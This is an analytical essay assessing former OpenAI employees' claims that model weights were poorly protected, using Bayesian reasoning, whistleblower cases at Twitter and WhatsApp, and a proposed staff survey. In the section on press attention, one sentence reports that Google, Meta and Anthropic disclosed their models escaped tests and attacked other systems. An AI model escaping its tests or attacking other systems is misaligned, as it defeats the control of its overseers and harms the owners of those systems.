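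The former employees' judgments of security also depend on what they expect from AI. Saunders thought AGI was plausible within three years. Someone who believes that will call security inadequate when a colleague who expects slow progress would call it normal for a software company. Aschenbrenner's standard was protection against foreign states. RAND thought in 2024 that no company could stop the most capable of them, so by that standard "egregiously insufficient" might describe security at every lab.

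Aschenbrenner's finances attract the most suspicion. He launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, at the same time as his essays of that name. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the fund managed more than $1.5 billion by October 2025 and had gained 47 per cent after fees in the first half of that year. It buys shares in chipmakers, power companies and other businesses likely to benefit from AI. Some former colleagues suspected that he had been preparing the fund while still at OpenAI. One former OpenAI researcher credited him with telling powerful people what suited the mood of the moment, including that America needed to take AI security more seriously, and added, "Even if the details were wrong, the timing was perfect."

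Goldman also reports that, according to several researchers, at a holiday party Aschenbrenner told Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, how many AI chips OpenAI had. Two people said they overheard the remark. Aschenbrenner and Wang both deny it. If the story is true, he carelessly disclosed the sort of information he accused the labs of leaking, in the kind of loose party talk he complained about.

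### The reply

Working on alignment rather than security weakens Saunders's account less than it might seem. Alignment researchers often need the weights for their work, so they are among the people whose access is in question, and they can discover that a restriction fails to stop them without working in security. His lack of a security role would matter more if he had claimed that nobody would have noticed a theft, but he did not.

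His wish for regulation is also a weaker motive than it first appears. None of the measures he requested in his opening statement was a security rule, and he had other arguments for them, such as hurried testing and his old team's struggle to get resources. He could have left out the sentence about GPT-4 without weakening any of his requests. Hawley said at the hearing that the executives who had testified before always seemed to have a large financial interest in what they said, and that these witnesses had less of one.

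Aschenbrenner wrote his memo in 2023, well before his fund launched, and showed it to people who could end his career. The fund gives him a reason to exaggerate how soon AGI will come, because the shares it holds should rise if investors agree with him. It is less clear how the fund profits from the claim that American labs leak. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, investors sold AI shares, and Aschenbrenner's fund bought as prices fell. The fund could still benefit if fear of China leads governments to spend more on AI. Even so, the fund is a better reason to discount his forecasts than to discount his description of OpenAI.

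Speaking out could also hurt former employees financially. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner risked or gave up large sums in equity when they refused to sign exit agreements. People who spoke after OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement clause in May 2024, including Saunders at the Senate, probably risked less equity. But they still risked making it harder to find another job in an industry where a few companies do most of the hiring.

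Lying to Congress is a crime, but the law does not punish an honest mistake about how many colleagues could get past the controls. A prosecutor would also struggle to disprove vague claims such as "hundreds" or "long periods of time". The oath therefore makes outright invention unlikely but does much less to rule out exaggeration. However, OpenAI had the permission records and might have produced them, which gave Saunders a reason to stay close to what he knew.

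### What OpenAI has denied

People who believe the former employees often note that the companies dispute the tone of the accusations but not the facts. OpenAI's statements mostly fit that pattern.

OpenAI responded to *A Right to Warn* by praising its own record, and said the claims in Gladstone's report were unclear and seemed outdated. It disagreed with Aschenbrenner's "characterizations of our security", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. In these replies, OpenAI did not deny any specific flaw.

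OpenAI did contest some facts. It denied that Aschenbrenner's concerns had led to his departure and said the 2023 break-in happened before he arrived. In NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, it also denied that the shared code store held weights or that the 2023 hacker got beyond company-wide Slack channels.

These denials limit what the staff's complaints can prove, but none of them contradicts Saunders, and the record of his hearing contains no reply from the company. That silence counts slightly in his favour. OpenAI could have said that only a few dozen people were ever able to copy GPT-4, and its later denial about the code store shows that it will respond on such points when it has a good answer. Still, a company's lawyers may prefer silence to an argument with a Senate witness, and no company can easily prove that it had no security flaws during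 unspecified periods.

### How far one witness should move an estimate

Bayes' rule combines a witness's statement with what someone believed beforehand. A person who thinks a reported weakness is as likely to have existed as not starts at odds of 1 to 1, or 50 per cent. She then estimates how many times more likely such testimony would be if the weakness existed than if it did not, and multiplies the odds by that number.

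Starting from even odds, if the testimony is ten times as likely when the weakness existed as when it didn't, the probability that it existed rises to 91 per cent (odds of 10 to 1). If the testimony is only twice as likely, the probability rises to 67 per cent (2 to 1). Most engineers never testify to the Senate, so the testimony is improbable either way, but how far the odds move depends only on the ratio between the two likelihoods.

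Saunders testified under oath and had access to OpenAI's systems himself, which raises the likelihood ratio for his account. He gave no dates and may have misjudged his colleagues' access, which lowers it. Anything from two to ten seems defensible, and no published evidence narrows the range much. The result also depends on the starting probability. If that is 20 per cent, a ratio of ten raises it to 71 per cent, while a ratio of two raises it to only 33 per cent. Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at careful labs, which is a reason to start above 50 per cent, at least on the question of whether many people could have taken a model.

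A former employee's claim is weaker evidence when many people could have made it. Suppose that 200 people have left a company, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of making the claim if it is true and a 0.1 per cent chance if it is false. A claim from one person chosen in advance would be ten times as likely if it were true, which would raise a starting estimate of 50 per cent to 91 per cent. But the public hears from whoever chooses to speak. The chance that at least one of the 200 makes the claim is 87 per cent if it is true and 18 per cent if it is false. That ratio is a little under five, which raises the same starting estimate to 83 per cent.

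A second witness helps only as far as he brings new information. Suppose that each of two witnesses, working separately, would report a weakness half the time if it existed and one time in 20 if it did not. Each report then multiplies the odds that the weakness exists by ten, so two multiply them by 100. The second report raises the odds by less than that factor of ten if the witness may only be repeating what the first one's colleagues told him, because he would then say the same thing whether or not it was true.

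| Chance that the second witness only repeats the first one's source | Second report multiplies the odds by | Probability after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 99% |
| 10% | 3.8 | 97% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 93% |
| 100% | 1 | 91% |

Even a one-in-ten chance that the second report repeats the first removes most of its value as evidence, because if both are wrong, the most likely reason is that they repeat the same false rumour. Saunders and Aschenbrenner probably drew on some of the same information, although they made different claims. Aschenbrenner called OpenAI's protection against foreign theft inadequate but did not publicly say that hundreds of engineers could bypass it. The former researcher who spoke to Gladstone came much closer to Saunders's claim. His account would add considerable support if he found the flaws independently, but only detail if he is Saunders.

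### Zatko and Twitter

Security chiefs at other technology companies have made similar accusations, and there has been more time to test them. Peiter Zatko, a hacker known as Mudge, joined Twitter in late 2020 after a major hack of its systems. Its chief executive, Parag Agrawal, fired him in January 2022. Zatko's lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid then wrote to the Justice Department, the SEC and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Zatko alleged that half of Twitter's servers ran outdated, vulnerable software and that thousands of employees had wide and poorly tracked access to its core software, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in September 2022.

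Zatko had more direct knowledge than Saunders, because security was his job, and he was more specific, in a complaint that ran to 84 pages. But he had motives of his own, since Twitter had fired him and he could qualify for a financial reward from the SEC, according to a Washington Post report in the Press Herald. The Post interviewed more than a dozen current and former employees for its story.

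Senator Marsha Blackburn tested Zatko's knowledge directly by asking whether he had been in calls or meetings with the FTC where he "heard specific misrepresentations made by Twitter". *Why Twitter executives shouldn’t sweat a whistleblower’s Senate testimony too much* (Carpenter, 2022) describes such a pointed question as rare at a congressional hearing. Blackburn was also at the 2024 hearing on AI, but nobody there asked Saunders how he knew about OpenAI's vulnerabilities.

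Later proceedings did little to show whether Zatko was right. Twitter shareholders sued on the day he testified, saying the company had misled them about security. A judge permanently dismissed the case in March 2024 and criticized their "puzzling and burdensome complaint", according to Law360's *William Baker v. Twitter, Inc. et al*. The dismissal came before any trial of the facts, so it does not show that Twitter's servers were up to date.

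The FTC's work can also be misread, in this case as support for Zatko. Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty for misleading users about their data, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order* (2023). But it agreed in May 2022, months before he testified, and the case concerned its use of people's email addresses and phone numbers to target advertisements. The FTC investigated again after Elon Musk bought the company that October. Former executives then gave sworn evidence that security and privacy had suffered, but this decline came after Zatko had left. One said that departures had left nobody responsible for about 37 per cent of the company's privacy controls, according to CyberScoop's *Former Twitter executives*.

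Twitter, now X, asked the FTC in May 2026 to stop supervising it. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026) cites an outside assessor who found no material breach of the FTC's order between May 2023 and May 2025. The group Check My Ads objected. It quoted the FTC's account of an episode in which Musk gave instructions that would have violated the order and long-serving security staff stepped in. Neither side's evidence covers 2021, the year Zatko knew best. More than four years after he testified, no court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on his main claims about that year.

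### Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at WhatsApp, made a claim in 2025 that closely resembles Saunders's. In a lawsuit against WhatsApp's owner, Meta, he said that an attack simulated by staff in September 2021 had revealed that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data. He said they could "move or steal such data without detection or audit trail". *Breaking Down the WhatsApp Whistleblower Lawsuit* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that he listed five other failures, including the lack of a security team on duty around the clock. Meta denies that it retaliated against him.

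Unlike Saunders, Baig gave a month, a number and a method of discovery. If Baig is right, a large and experienced technology company left sensitive user data open to at least a thousand engineers, which would make the claim of "hundreds" at a young and fast-growing OpenAI easier to believe. However, user data is a different asset from model weights, and engineers who keep a messaging service running may need access to some of it.

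The courts have so far considered the narrower question of whether the law protected Baig from dismissal for what he reported. In March 2026 Judge Laurel Beeler found that he had not adequately alleged that he reported breaches of the SEC's rules, but she let him revise his complaint (Bloomberg Law, *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader's Retaliation Lawsuit*, 2026). By September the court had accepted, based on a revised complaint, that some of his reports could qualify (Berg, *Meta Trims But Can't End Cybersecurity Pro's Retaliation Suit*, 2026). On 27 November a judge ruled that Meta and three executives must face the retaliation claim (Eslinger, *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit*, 2026).

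At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and asks whether they would amount to a case. So neither the dismissal in March nor the ruling in November established whether 1,500 engineers could have copied the data. If the case reaches trial, Meta may have to produce the results of the 2021 exercise. An internal record of that kind would also settle the argument about GPT-4.

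In a separate WhatsApp case, users sued Meta based on claims by unnamed whistleblowers that employees could read private messages by filing an internal request. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *ANONYMOUS AND UNSUBSTANTIATED* (2026). She did not require the whistleblowers' names, but she did require basic facts showing that they had first-hand knowledge or some other reliable basis for their claims. The fraud claims also needed the "who, what, when, where, and how". She refused to punish the users' lawyers for bringing a baseless case, because Meta's technical evidence did not rule out every way of accessing the messages.

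A court's standard is useful for readers, though newspapers need not meet it. Reuters' phrase "familiar with the matter" would probably fail it. Saunders would do better, since he said the vulnerabilities would have allowed him personally to take the models, but he would have trouble answering "when" and "how".

### How often whistleblowers turn out to be right

Research on other kinds of complaint offers a rough guide to how credible these accounts are. The 2024 report from NAVEX, a company that runs reporting hotlines for employers, covered more than a million complaints made the year before at several thousand organisations. The typical organisation confirmed a little under half of the complaints it investigated, and named complaints were confirmed more often than anonymous ones.

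That is close to the 50 per cent starting point in the example above, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that Saunders is right. Many hotline complaints concern colleagues' behaviour or other personnel matters. The employer also decides which complaints to confirm, and may be reluctant to confirm one about its own leaders. Few callers would repeat their complaint under oath on television, and those who would are probably surer of their facts than the average caller.

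In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had revealed about 17 per cent of them. Of the employees whose names were public, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or seen their duties change significantly as a result. This supports the argument that employees who speak out risk their careers. The study cannot show how often employees raise false alarms, because the researchers tried to exclude frivolous cases. Fraud is also easier to confirm afterwards than a weak access control, because a company that has inflated its profits eventually has to correct its accounts, while a company that fixes faulty permissions may leave no evidence for an outsider to find.

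## How representative the accounts are

A person's account of what they saw at work can be accurate without representing what their colleagues saw, how other companies operate, or how the same company operates two years later. The table lists the people who have made claims under their own names about how frontier labs protect their weights or research. It excludes current executives, who speak for their companies.

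| Speaker | Employer and team | Employed | Spoke | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | OpenAI, Superalignment | About 2021 to February 2024 | 2024 | Hundreds of engineers could have stolen GPT-4 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, Superalignment | 2023 to April 2024 | 2023, 2024 | Foreign states could steal weights and secrets |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, head of Superalignment | To May 2024 | 2024 | Security needed more effort |
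| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, governance | To April 2024 | 2026 | OpenAI seemed to have "very bad security" around its agents |
| Will DePue | OpenAI, research | To April 2026 | 2026 | AI leaders put speed ahead of security |
| Calvin French-Owen | OpenAI, technical staff | May 2024 to June 2025 | 2025 | OpenAI was secretive and divided up access to Slack |
| Jacob Coxon | OpenAI, then Anthropic, pre-training | About three years, to September 2026 | 2026 | Chinese spies are probably inside both companies |
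| Jeffrey Ladish | Anthropic, security | To 2022 | 2024 | AI companies were not on track to secure weights |
| Helen Toner | OpenAI, board member | 2021 to 2023 | 2026 | Labs are vulnerable to insiders |

Seven of the eight former employees had worked at OpenAI, so the accounts lean heavily towards one company. Four of the eight worked on safety or governance, including Saunders and Aschenbrenner, who made the most serious claims about theft.

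### Who is missing

Ladish is the only person in the table who was on a lab's security team. While he was still at Anthropic, he and Heim called for more work on the subject in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*. In February 2024 he gave a talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024). He said that at one point in 2022 he and Ben Mann were Anthropic's entire security team, and both were part-time.

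Ladish was in a position to know how Anthropic staffed its security, and Saunders gave no comparable detail about OpenAI. But Anthropic had not yet released a product in 2022, so the size of its security team then is a poor guide to who could copy Claude later.

Herbert-Voss was OpenAI's first security hire and now runs a company that automates hacking tests. His interview, summarised in TBPN Digest's *RunSybil raises $40M to automate offensive security* (2026), is about how AI changes hacking rather than how OpenAI protected its models. People who stay in the security business have a commercial reason to be discreet, because few clients would hire a tester who discusses a former employer's weaknesses.

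No former employee of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI appears to have publicly described how their company protects its weights. Some former employees would have learned little about this in their jobs. David Evan Harris, who testified alongside Saunders, worked at Meta from 2018 to 2023 on civic integrity and responsible AI, according to Hendrix. Meta also published the weights of its main Llama models from 2023, so its staff had less to warn about. Baig, the former WhatsApp security head, also worked for Meta, but his claim concerns user data.

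### Other staff at OpenAI

The number of former employees who publicly criticize a lab's security doesn't show how many others agree with them. Suppose that 500 people have left a lab and six have publicly called its security weak. It could be that 12 of the 500 thought so and half of them spoke publicly, or that 300 thought so and one in 50 did.

People who are content with security have little reason to write about it, so the public record is more negative than staff opinion. But some critics also keep quiet. In March 2024, TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* quoted Jeremie Harris of Gladstone on the lab employees who had confided in his firm. He said many thought they would probably lose their influence over important decisions if they went public.

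French-Owen's account is useful because he was not on a safety team and described OpenAI's culture in general. In *Reflections on OpenAI*, he called it "a very secretive place" where he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. Staff used a handful of Slack workspaces with different permissions, and the company guarded its revenue and spending figures more closely. But he regularly read news stories about things OpenAI had not yet announced to its own staff, which suggests that people were leaking.

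The company French-Owen described sounds less careless than the one Aschenbrenner described, but French-Owen joined a month after OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner, according to the dates in Thubron, *Former OpenAI staffer reveals culture of secrecy, speed, and X obsession*. Secrecy about projects is also different from control over files, since an engineer forbidden to discuss a model with friends may still be able to copy it.

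DePue's post shows that at least one researcher outside the safety teams thought AI leaders put speed first. No other named employee has similarly supported the claim that hundreds of engineers could have taken GPT-4.

### Why so many of the critics come from OpenAI

The simplest explanation for the pattern would be weaker security at OpenAI. If so, people who have worked at several labs should rate OpenAI worse, and outsiders should find it easier to break into. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic but gave a single estimate for spies being inside both. He also had little time to compare them, since he spent only four months at Anthropic. Hacktron reached OpenAI's code, while Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach Anthropic's code, but two break-ins by different teams are too few to rank the companies.

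OpenAI's safety staff also left during unusually bitter disputes. If conflict leads to these accounts, other labs with bitter departures should have similar critics. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, has sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns about its Grok chatbot and trying to add safeguards. Developments Today's *A whistleblower-style case is putting internal AI safety culture under a spotlight* describes allegations about the harm Grok might do, not the theft of its model weights. A bitter departure therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a complaint about weight security, although one lawsuit is weak evidence.

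OpenAI's exit terms would be expected to keep former employees quiet until May 2024 but not afterwards, which is roughly what happened. Exit terms could explain the silence at other labs only if those labs' terms were stricter than OpenAI's have been since then. There appears to be no public comparison of the labs' contracts. The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) covers a related topic, how staff can report concerns. OpenAI provided a link to a public policy, while xAI and Anthropic said theirs were not public.

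Some similar lapses at other labs have come to light without help from staff, as we would expect if reporters simply look harder at OpenAI. Krebs on Security (2025), a news site, reported that an xAI employee had exposed a key that gave access to at least 60 private or specially trained models, some of them apparently unreleased. GitGuardian, a firm that looks for leaked credentials, warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April. The key let people use the models but not copy their weights. Even so, the lapse shows why silence from xAI's former staff doesn't prove that its security is good. Ding's thefts at Google also came to light without a public complaint from a colleague.

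Press attention is hard to separate from real weakness, because reporters focus on labs that have problems. Frenkel and colleagues write that OpenAI receives particular scrutiny because its models have been involved in more known worrying incidents than any other lab's. They also report that Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other systems.

People who are content with security tend to stay silent at every lab, so their silence explains the difference between companies only if staff elsewhere were happier with security than staff at OpenAI. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that only OpenAI had problems, but not to establish whether OpenAI's were worse or how much of the pattern comes from disputes, contracts and press interest.

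### Saunders's claim about the whole industry

Gladstone's interviews give some support to Saunders's inference that shared incentives make the problem industry-wide. According to TIME, the firm's 2024 report said many labs' technical staff privately thought their security could not resist a sustained theft campaign by a sophisticated attacker. Former insiders also told Harris and Harris that poor controls at many labs began with a culture that favoured speed.

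Gladstone spoke to more than 200 people for the 2024 report, including staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. But VentureBeat's *Money and politics continue to merge in AI safety* notes that the total also included government employees and other experts, so the number of lab staff was smaller, perhaps much smaller. Sophisticated attackers are also hard to stop, and a lab could fail to stop one and still have sound controls against its own engineers.

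The labs all face competitive pressure, but they differ in size, age and infrastructure. Google ran a large security operation long before it sold a chatbot, and the speaker in *Security* said most people look to it as a leader in the field. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times that security was "far lower" at smaller labs than at giants such as Google and Microsoft. If he is right, what Saunders saw at OpenAI is a better guide to other young labs than to Google DeepMind, although Google's advantages did not stop Ding.

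Joshua Saxe, of the security firm Abundant Security, told Frenkel and colleagues that OpenAI's security was about what he would expect from a research lab that had grown very quickly and focused on beating its competitors. All the labs compete, but a company that grew more slowly, or inherited a parent company's systems, would not have had the same trouble.

Labs may allow wide access to research partly for reasons that have little to do with racing each other. According to NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and helps them find breakthroughs, and because the field grew out of universities. A lab with no competitors might let its researchers read each other's work for the same reasons.

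A lab under competitive pressure can add protection before it has to, as Anthropic did in May 2025. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution, although it had not determined that its own policy required them. The safeguards included measures to protect the model's weights from non-state attackers. These measures would not have met Aschenbrenner's standard, because he worried mainly about states.

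They also did not fully answer Saunders's concern. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critical post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, points out that the policy promises less protection against "insiders". The critic takes the word to mean Anthropic's own staff, and argues that it should not cover Amazon or Google employees who have lasting access to machines that process the weights. On either reading, the policy promises less protection against the kind of thief Saunders described.

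Saunders's inference makes it likely that other labs have also neglected some security measures. He did not say that hundreds of engineers at each lab could have stolen its best model, and his inference does not justify assuming that they could.

### Whether the accounts describe the present

By mid-2025, most of OpenAI's staff had never worked there with Saunders. French-Owen worked there for just over a year, during which the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people, according to Willison (2025). He had joined three months after Saunders resigned, so at least two-thirds of the staff when he left had arrived after Saunders was gone.

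OpenAI's growth could have worsened an old weakness or helped to remove it. If the same share of staff could still get past the controls, three times as many people could steal a model. But a larger company has more reason to give different groups different permissions, and French-Owen's description of Slack suggests OpenAI was doing this. These restrictions may have been weak, since a Hacktron researcher told Frenkel and colleagues that the July 2026 break-in could have given him full access to OpenAI's Slack.

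People who have commented on how security has changed mostly say it has improved. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said there had been huge progress in two years, which gave him "a little bit of optimism". Several researchers told Harris and Harris that security at the labs had improved somewhat in the year before April 2025, but was still completely inadequate against attacks by states.

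The complaint about priorities is more current than the one about weights. DePue and the two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives complained about priorities as recently as 2026. No named former employee is known to have said that engineers could still get past the controls on OpenAI's weights after Saunders left.

### What a staff survey could show

No published survey appears to have asked lab staff how well their employers protect model weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas, none of them named security, and it surveys the companies themselves. Five of the nine completed the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The other four were xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral.

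Researchers do answer alarming questions when asked. Fortune (2026) reports that in a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. But the survey was not limited to lab staff, and it gives no information about who can copy a model.

AIWI, a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees, has come closer to the right sample. It invited staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI to take an anonymous survey developed with Coventry University. The questions cover raising concerns, including what stops people from speaking and how their employers respond. Respondents don't have to name their employer, and AIWI says it will not compare companies. It plans to publish a report, but no response rate or result appears to be public yet.

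AIWI's survey also shows how hard it is to offer anonymity. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but it also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey to catch impostors. This contradiction might discourage an engineer who is worried about losing her job from responding.

A better survey for this purpose would put the same questions to current and recently departed staff at every major lab, including the security teams. It would ask mainly about facts, such as whether the respondent's account could read the weights of an unreleased model in the past year, whether copying them required someone else's approval, and how long the company took to fix the last weakness the respondent reported. It would also ask security staff about monitoring, since researchers usually cannot answer those questions. An outside body would run the survey and publish results only for groups of,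 say, ten or more people. The companies would have to promise that answering did not breach anyone's confidentiality agreement.

Some people would still fear exposure, but an old technique called randomised response can reduce that fear. Each person privately tosses a coin, answers "yes" on heads whatever the truth is, and answers honestly on tails, so a "yes" doesn't reveal anyone's true answer. If 180 of 300 people say yes, about 150 did so because of the coin. The other 30 are from the roughly 150 people who answered honestly, so the true share is roughly 20 per cent. This estimate is less precise than one from a direct question, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way instead of under five.

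A low response rate would be a bigger problem. If only 30 per cent of staff replied, and 20 per cent of those said they could copy the weights, the share among all staff could be anywhere from 6 to 76 per cent. A count of permissions from the company's records would narrow that range, although it would miss anyone who could get round the controls.
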